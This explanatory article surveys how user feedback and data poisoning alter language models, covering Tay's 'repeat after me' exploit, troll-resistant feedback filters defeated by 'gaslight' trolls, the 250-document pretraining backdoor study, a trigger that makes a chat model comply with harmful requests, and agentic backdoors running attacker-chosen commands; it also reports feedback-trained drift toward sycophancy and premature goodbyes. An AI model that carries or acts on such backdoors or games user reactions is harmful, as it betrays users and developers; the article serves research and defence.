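# How User Interaction and Data Poisoning Change the Values of AI Models in Training

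## How outsiders can reach a model's training

Large language models are the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. What a model writes depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The company that builds a model runs the training, but people outside the company supply much of the material. They write web pages, work as hired annotators and rate replies, and their conversations can become training data. A few try to change the model on purpose by planting material where training will pick it up, which is called data poisoning. Many more change it unintentionally. What either group can do depends on the stage of training at which their input arrives. Changing the facts a model states, or its phrasing, is also different from changing its values.

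### The stages of training and who supplies them

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The training program takes a passage and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that comes next. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the model's average surprise over a passage of T tokens. The formula doesn't measure truth or decency, so training makes a sentence in the data more probable whoever wrote it and for whatever reason.

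Few developers publish what goes into pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. The team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. So anyone whose page the archive had copied by the end of 2024 had some chance of reaching the model, but posting the same text a thousand times would have helped little, because exact copies were removed. Writing text that scored highly on the quality filter would have helped more, because in the paper's example curve the top 5 per cent of documents appear seven times and the bottom 40 per cent are dropped.

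That filter's examples of good text included WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. These conversations therefore influenced which web pages were selected, well before Olmo 3 was trained to chat.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on a smaller set of requests paired with good replies, using the same kind of formula as pretraining. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) reports about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples for one version of Olmo 3, compared with 3.87 billion documents in pretraining. One fine-tuning example is a far larger share of its stage than one web page is of pretraining, but it does not necessarily have more influence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models".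 Logged user conversations can also be included if the company's rules allow training on them.

Preference tuning then trains the model on judgements of replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older procedure before proposing a simpler one. In the older procedure, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these picks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

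The better replies have mostly been picked by paid annotators who follow written guidelines. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why companies are turning to ordinary users instead: their feedback costs nothing, it is tied to commercial success, and it could help models tailor their replies to each person.

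Reinforcement learning can also use other scores. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and outsiders have little influence over that kind of reward signal. Other signals are easy for outsiders to influence. OpenAI says it uses its signals to try to capture correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

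The stages do not always run in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists models that went through reinforcement learning before a round of preference tuning, and one version of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

After a model's release, live use becomes another source of training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists several signals that a company can collect from a running chatbot: a vote, the mood of the user's next message, whether the user carries on talking, and whether they come back the next day. Users give some of these signals without deciding to rate anything.

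### What a conversation changes

In most chatbots, the weights stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes each reply from the weights and the text in its context. If a user asks it to talk like a pirate, it does so because the request is now part of that text. A new conversation starts without the request, so the model returns to its usual voice. Long conversations can noticeably change a model's behaviour in this way without any training.

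With stored memory, the product saves notes about a user and adds them to the text of later conversations, so an effect persists from one day to the next for that user. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had in some cases worsened sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. It said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Only a change in the weights alters the model for everybody. If the weights are fixed during a conversation, the conversation can change them only if someone later uses the transcript, or a score derived from it, in a training run. For example, when a user spends an evening persuading a chatbot that it should hate a certain group, only that transcript changes at first, and whether it affects the next version of the model depends on what the company does with it.

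Chen and colleagues treat this static design as the normal case and survey the alternative, continual learning, in which developers repeatedly update the weights as new material arrives. They focus on the danger that new training overwrites old skills. For outsiders, it matters more that what they type can change the model sooner, with less time for anyone to check the data first.

### Values, and changes that resemble them

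A model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some kinds of conduct over others across many situations. Observers infer these tendencies from behaviour, and calling them values does not imply that the model has or lacks inner experience.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured a narrower version of this idea in *Value Drifts*. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during fine-tuning and preference tuning. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers took the average of these judgements as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time.

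Fine-tuning changed the stances early and substantially. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised that probability by only 0.01 and moved the model towards support by 0.15.

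In the WildChat conversations, users chose the subjects and GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the answers. Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality probably came from those cautious answers, so the result should not be read as users passing on their opinions.

Preference tuning on a standard dataset changed the model's stances less, which the researchers think is because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same side. Under one method, support on climate change still rose by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs of answers with different stances, preference tuning could reshape the model's stances, in ways that varied with the method. Votes can therefore change a model's values if the replies people vote up express different values from those they vote down.

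A stance on immigration is only one part of a model's values, and several other changes can be mistaken for a change in values. One is a new false belief. If enough web pages give the wrong opening date for a bridge, a model may repeat that date without becoming more or less willing to lie, flatter or help with a crime.

A triggered behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when a particular cue is present. For example, a model may answer normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then produce nonsense or faulty code. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the testers do not know the phrase. The triggered response may look vicious, but a response tied to one phrase is not yet a tendency across many situations.

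A change in a model's style can spread widely without meaning much. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins without any outsider planting the habit. The company had trained in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward signal for it happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew outside that setting at nearly the same relative rate, and OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's own outputs as fine-tuning examples reinforced it.

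OpenAI began training a later model, GPT-5.5, before finding the cause. It added an instruction to its coding tool against mentioning the creatures, and published a command that let users remove it. The instruction suppressed the habit in the model's output but did not remove it from the weights.

A change in a model's values is a change in its general disposition. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it added a small fraction of examples rewarding "beneficial traits" to an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture, and that the model's behaviour improved beyond the kinds of case in those examples. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it describes the right kind of evidence. To show that a disposition has changed, researchers have to find the same tendency in situations unlike the training data, because a test that repeats the training material cannot distinguish a disposition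 from a memorised answer.

### From a thumbs-up to the weights

Votes from live users fit badly into a procedure that needs pairs of replies, because a user sees one reply and presses thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, most often, nothing. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this kind of data, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses it borrows. The method keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model. It adjusts the new model so that replies with a thumbs-up become more likely than they were under the reference model, and replies with a thumbs-down less likely.

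The measure of how far a reply has moved is the method's implicit reward:

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply once in a thousand tries and the new model gives it twice in a thousand. The reply is now twice as likely, so r = ln 2, or about 0.69. If it had become half as likely, r would be −0.69. At the start of training, the two models are the same, so r is zero for every reply. The word "reward" is a little misleading, because r measures only how much more or less likely training has made a reply, and the judgement of whether the reply was good comes entirely from the vote.

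KTO passes the difference between r and a baseline through an S-shaped curve. The baseline estimates how far the new model has moved from the reference in general. The curve flattens at both ends, so a reply with an extreme r barely changes the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this gives some protection against mistaken votes, but it also means ignoring some correct lessons that are hard to learn. It may not protect against a deliberate voter, since a patient one can vote only on replies the model already gives fairly often.

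Developers can also give scarce votes more weight. In one experiment, the team discarded 90 per cent of the approved replies and gave each remaining one a weight of 13.33, compared with 1 for each disapproved reply. The model still did as well as one trained on full pairs. On a service where few people press thumbs-up, a developer who uses this method multiplies the influence of those who do.

DPO, the simpler method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, instead requires two replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their implicit rewards. With either method, a vote applies to the whole reply. If a user votes for a reply because they liked the joke at the end, training also raises the probability of any dubious medical advice in it.

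Voting also gives an outsider less direct control than writing a web page, where the outsider chooses every word that the model will learn to predict. A voter can normally reward or punish only responses the model has produced, but can partly control those responses by choosing the prompt well.

### Poisoners and ordinary users

A poisoner supplies material intended to cause a particular change in the model, whereas drift is a gradual change that nobody intended. Williams and colleagues give four reasons why user feedback can push a model in a bad direction: people like to hear their views confirmed, they judge by the short term, they cannot see everything the chatbot has done, and some of them want to encourage harmful behaviour. Only the last of these is poisoning. Removing a poisoner's material should also remove the planted change, but drift comes from a tendency that many people share,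 so it continues if any one of them is removed.

Meta's experiment with its own chatbot, reported by Han and colleagues, is a clear example of ordinary users influencing a model's training. Users of Meta AI could press and hold a reply to leave a heart, the "Love" reaction, and about 0.1 per cent of messages received one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict which replies would get one. They used its score in reinforcement learning alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

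| Weight on the "Love" score | Change in "Love" reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The smaller rise in hearts is barely statistically significant (p = 0.034), while the larger is clearly significant. Even the larger rise was small in absolute terms, from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye more often, because people often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, and training on those hearts made farewells more common. With the strongest weighting, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished.

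Most of these changes are in style, but ending conversations early is closer to a change in conduct. Both altered versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta also found that the reward model tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. If training had given this reward more weight and had no separate safety score, the model could have become less willing to refuse, which would be a change in values.

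Some reactions in the same stream were hostile. The team tried to filter out data that worked against safety, but this brought only marginal improvement, so they left the adversarial examples in and relied on the safety score. Looking harder for attackers would not have revealed the cause of the goodbyes, because the people who sent a heart at the end of a chat were using the button as Meta intended.

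## Early chatbots exposed to the public

Hostile users were a familiar problem by the time Meta trained models on users' heart reactions. Meta's earlier chatbot papers all cite Tay as a warning. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later. The public record only partly supports the common account that Tay learned racism from the internet.

### Tay, March 2016

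Microsoft's research division and its Bing search engine team built Tay to hold casual conversations in the style of a young American woman. Tay replied to people on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft presented Tay as research and hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its existing chatbot in China. It also advertised that Tay would learn from its conversations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

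Within hours, users were sending Tay racist and misogynist messages. Some came from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Some users had found that if they wrote "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, Tay would post the sentence. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written. A list of banned words would have stopped some of these tweets, but Fortune (2016) noted that Microsoft had apparently not set up automatic filters for specific terms.

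A model can copy a sentence on request without any change in its weights, so these tweets are not evidence of learning. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a post on a security blog, attributes the whole incident to users abusing this one flaw. That is probably too strong, because some of the offensive tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

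A reply like that could have several causes, and the tweet alone isn't enough to tell which one produced it. Microsoft had built Tay from what it called "relevant public data", which may already have contained such remarks. Tay may have picked up the idea from earlier messages in the conversation, or stored phrases from other users and reused them. Microsoft may also have been updating Tay's weights as messages came in.

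Tay's opinions were also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it both called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now", which gives little sign of stable values on that subject. Some of its better replies may not have come from the model. After users pressed Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video-game world, it began answering questions about Gamergate with nearly identical sentences against it. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in.

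Microsoft gave reporters more than one explanation for Tay's behavior. One statement said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which encouraged the popular view that Tay had learned those responses. Snopes (2016) quoted this statement after remarking that Tay had proved itself capable of learning something. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports a spokesperson saying that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which describes how Tay replied, not how it learned.

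Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. Lee admitted a "critical oversight", but The Washington Post pointed out that he did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. Lee also wrote that "AI systems feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", but did not explain how Tay had done so.

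In these statements, Microsoft neither disclosed a change to Tay's weights nor ruled one out. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from the abuse, and it is still unclear. Users got Tay to publish offensive text, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that those users changed the model.

Tay came back once, a week later, when Microsoft accidentally put it online during testing. According to Fortune (2016), it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private.

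### Lee Luda, 2020–21

Scatter Lab built the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also written Iruda, using the words of people who had not agreed to this use and in most cases had never spoken to the chatbot. The company gave Lee Luda the persona of a 20-year-old student and offered it on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. In January 2021, users complained that the chatbot made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks.

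South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Luda, and its findings, summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, describe the chatbot's design in a way that Microsoft never did for Tay. Scatter Lab also ran apps that collected people's private messages, including one that gave dating advice based on them. The company used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 people, to train Luda's model, and did not delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. It then built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties and programmed Luda to choose its replies from that database.

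Private chats therefore shaped Luda's conduct both through training, which influenced the model's choice of reply, and through the database, which supplied the words. When Luda gave users names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times, it may have been repeating messages that people had once written to friends. Insults could have reached users in the same way. Scatter Lab could have removed such messages from the database without retraining the model, but any learned tendency to choose insulting replies would have remained. The published findings do not separate the two causes.

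In April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about 93,000 dollars, for eight violations of privacy law. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the affected users up to 400,000 won each, a judgment that Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists as under appeal. Both decisions were based on the use of personal data without proper consent. Luda was not trained live, so Scatter Lab had time to clean the messages before anyone spoke to it, but the company did not remove even personal details.

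### BlenderBot 3, August 2022

Meta planned for hostile users from the start when it released BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, partly to collect conversations and ratings for later training. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that could search the web and keep notes about the person it was talking to. The subtitle refers to an agent that "continually learns", but a footnote says that training happens in large batches and "the model is not updated online". Conversations could therefore change the weights only through later training.

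Only adults in the United States could take part, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. They could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it, such as "Rude / Inappropriate". A safety classifier, a separate model that sorts text into safe and unsafe, checked the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If it flagged either, the chatbot changed the subject. Shuster and colleagues acknowledged that users could still get past these checks.

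Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 227,600 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed about a quarter as adversarial, meaning that the classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages in the conversation. Paid online workers then judged samples from both groups and found 0.59 per cent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4 per cent in adversarial ones.

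The conversations did not update the weights, so users did not cause this fourfold difference by training the model. Part of it may come from the sorting, if the chatbot's own flagged replies counted towards the 5 per cent. The rest came from what users typed. A chatbot with fixed weights can behave worse with people who provoke it, which is another reason not to infer from Tay's tweets that its weights had changed.

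### Separating helpful users from trolls

Meta still had to decide whose feedback to trust. A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), introduced a test called SafetyMix. It involved training a small safety classifier on 200 messages from simulated users, who each supplied about ten messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were helpers, who labelled correctly, and the rest were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time.

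The filters rely on cross-validation. The training program divides the messages into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this until every message has a prediction, then treats any label that contradicts its prediction as suspect. One filter removes every message with a suspect label. Another removes all messages from users with too many suspect labels. A combined filter removes all messages from the worst users, then the suspect messages from everyone else.

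The researchers measured the finished classifier's error rate on 1,000 clean test messages. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50 per cent. The last column gives the error rate when they removed the mislabelled data perfectly, which is possible only in a simulation.

| Who supplied the data | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users | Remove both | Perfect removal |
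|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Half trolls who label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half "gaslight" trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter cut the error from 31 to 12 per cent, close to the best possible result. Removing whole users reduced the error less on its own, because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave. The combined filter caught 83 per cent of the trolls' bad examples, but nearly half of what it removed was good data. Without any trolls, it raised the error only from 4 to 5 per cent.

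Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that never bans a user outright. It begins with a trust score for each example:

f = y·p + (1 − y)(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the user labelled the message unsafe and 0 if safe, and p is the model's estimated probability that it is unsafe. A score near 1 means the model's prediction matches the user's label. The method then combines this score with the average score of the user's other examples, using a weight α, and removes the example if the result is below a threshold.

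Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and a doubtful label has a score of 0.4. The label stays if the user's other labels average 0.9, which gives a result of 0.65, but is removed if they average 0.2, which gives 0.3. A user with a good record can therefore occasionally disagree with the model. This method reduced the error with ordinary trolls to 15 per cent and did no harm when all the users were helpers.

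Gaslight trolls defeated all of these filters by submitting only unsafe messages written to look harmless and labelling every one safe. Each method that removed or relabelled examples made the classifier perform worse than it did with no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that the models failed because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so nothing contradicted the trolls' labels. An attacker who knows about the filter would presumably choose this approach.

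The same weakness affects any chatbot that learns by imitating its users. People do not label their own messages, so the chatbot learns from every message as if it were acceptable, just as it would if a gaslight troll had labeled them. The researchers faced this problem with 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and used an existing safety classifier in place of the missing labels. They found that taking a user's other messages into account again helped to identify the poor ones. They tested only detection and did not train a chatbot on the filtered messages.

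### From filtered feedback to a new model

Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations with users and published the results in June 2023. They tested training methods on a smaller version and scored its replies with a reward model. Adding all the users' messages, good and bad, to the training data lowered the share of replies scored as good from about 83 to 79 per cent. The share rose to 90 per cent when they used the reward model to sort the chatbot's past replies into good and bad, then trained the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad.

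Filtering out unreliable users helped much less here than on SafetyMix, probably because real voters were far more honest than the simulated trolls. A reward model trained on users' raw votes matched careful human judgements 80.7 per cent of the time, and filtering by user raised this to 82 per cent. People who sent abuse often still voted sincerely, and even in adversarial conversations the paid workers approved of 81 per cent of the replies that users had liked.

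Paying for better labels helped more. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgements by paid workers reached 88.8 per cent accuracy, well above the accuracy achieved with about 94,000 user votes. Adding the filtered votes to the paid judgements raised accuracy to 89.2 per cent.

Training on the sorted replies made the smaller chatbot better at conversation but slightly less safe in the most hostile conversations, where the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. Meta fixed this with separate training examples in which the chatbot responded to unsafe conversations by suggesting another subject. When the examples all used the same sentence, the chatbot began to use it in harmless conversations too. The team varied the wording and trained the chatbot not to change the subject unnecessarily, after which 99.6 per cent of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe.

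That is a large change in conduct, but it is weaker evidence of a change in values, because the training taught one way of avoiding trouble and the researchers tested it on conversations from the same website. In Meta's own evaluation of the full-size models, human evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3.

### Immediate exposure and delayed learning

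The delay between conversation and training made Meta's filtering possible. A filter that judges users by their record needs several messages from each of them. A system that learned from every message as it arrived would have to trust or reject a new user's first message before the user had a record. The delay also gave Meta time to hire people to check samples and to discard, before release, a training method that made the chatbot worse.

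A delay before retraining on user conversations protects only the next model. BlenderBot 3's users still had a chatbot that people could goad into rudeness, and they waited ten months for the improved version. Cursor's developer retrains its coding model from live use every few hours. Such a short cycle can correct a fault much sooner but leaves less time to notice a bad batch of data. Luda's developer had time to notice problems in its data but wasted it. Microsoft never disclosed how Tay learned, so although Tay is usually cited as a chatbot that learned from the public with no delay, the case is better evidence for checking a chatbot's output than for any particular way of training it.

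## The 250-document experiment on poisoning pretraining data

Meta could judge a chatbot user by their earlier messages, but developers rarely have such a record for the people who write web pages, and nobody can read all the text that goes into pretraining. One person's pages make up a tiny share of that text. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) published evidence that this dilution protects models less than earlier work had assumed.

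### From a percentage to a fixed number

Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned up to 0.1 per cent of it. Percentages like this make large models look safe, because developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter (weight). By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1 per cent of them, an attacker would need to get 260 million tokens into the data, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

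Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker's task grows in this way. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

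The team trained models of four sizes with three amounts of poison, making 12 configurations. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which added another 12. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it straight after pretraining. According to Anthropic's account of the work, researchers can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as ones that produce faulty code, only after fine-tuning the model.

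The researchers measured it with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of L, the average surprise that pretraining reduces. If a model gives every token it writes a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the two perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded by that point.

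### What 250 documents did

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate values near the end of training, taken from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
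| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, for a total of about 420,000. That was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the smallest model had the weakest backdoor of the four.

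The team tried only three amounts of poisoned documents, so 250 is an approximate threshold, and the true requirement for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to rise after training had covered about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the 600-million-parameter model, it began to rise later, at roughly 150 to 250, and halving or doubling the amount of clean text barely changed that point.

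Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. Another, simpler reason is probably that ordinary web pages almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them gives the model little evidence against what it has learned about that phrase. The "gaslight" trolls in Ju and colleagues' simulation benefited from a similar lack of contradicting evidence.

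### Changing the behaviour and the arrangement of the data

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so the team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. This change is more specific because the model has to keep writing sensible text. The team used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers published copies saved at many points during training, so the researchers could resume from the halfway point instead of training a model from scratch.

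The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The models kept writing English when the trigger was absent, and mostly did so when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

The model needed more poisoned examples in total when the team packed more of them into each batch. A batch is the set of examples a training program processes before it adjusts the weights once, which is called a gradient step. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples fill about ten batches if they make up a tenth of each, but only two if they make up half. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to go through a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. This is unlikely to hinder an attacker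 who posts poisoned documents on the web, since a few hundred documents scattered through billions would rarely share a batch.

The backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean data alone, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison. They had only three curves to compare, and two of them crossed, so they did not claim a general rule. In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training run. The backdoor had weakened by the end of the run but still worked some of the time.

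### A backdoor for harmful requests

The backdoor closest to a change in values was in a fine-tuning experiment. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on three kinds of example: harmless requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request contained a trigger and the answer complied. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The pattern was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through the company's public service, but the attack needed more poisoned examples.

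The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80 per cent for a dataset of 1,000 and 76 per cent for a dataset of 100,000. Adding three or four more poisoned examples to the larger dataset brings the rate back to 80 per cent. This is why the paper's title calls the number of poisoned examples needed "near-constant". The team acknowledges that other formulas would fit the same results about as well, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the range they tested.

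The fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. This attack would also be harder for an outsider than posting a web page, because companies choose their fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply some of that data, but say there has been less research on how practical this would be.

### Where the fixed number may not hold

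To change a model's values, someone would need an effect that appears without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a modest effect of this kind in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new answers favouring the same company.

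In the pretrained models, the effect seemed to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the training data. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data moved the 65-million-parameter model 18.6 percentage points towards the favoured company, and poisoning 0.01 per cent moved the 709-million-parameter model 17.6 points. The larger model trained on about 11 times as much text, so each model saw nearly 3 million poisoned tokens. With a tenth as much poison, the smaller model shifted 9.5 points and the larger one 11.1. The models differed in size as well as in the amount of training data, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

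Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite in fine-tuning, where the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. They instructed one model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, while writing brief answers to everyday prompts. They deleted every answer that referred to the subject or seemed favourable to it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models then often named the subject when asked for their favourite religion, leader or country. In the tests with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

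The clean examples may explain the disagreement. In Draganov and colleagues' experiment, they were answers to the same sort of prompts as the poisoned examples, so each one could pull the model back towards its normal behaviour. Web pages comparing Citroën with Renault are much rarer, so they would provide less of this correction. If this is right, a fixed number of poisoned documents will be least effective at changing a model's values, because values affect its responses in many ordinary situations, which are common in clean training data. None of these experiments tested this directly.

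Damage to a model's general ability takes more poison still. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a vary with the model's size and the stage of training. The researchers used larger shares than the backdoor studies because they wanted to see general damage, and they did not test a trigger.

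### Harmful actions and larger models

A backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions could do much more damage than one that makes it produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in models trained as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer by writing commands for it to run. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 short documents. They then put every model through clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

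An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9 per cent with the middle one and 92.7 per cent with the largest. A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, with a success rate of 10.5 per cent on the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

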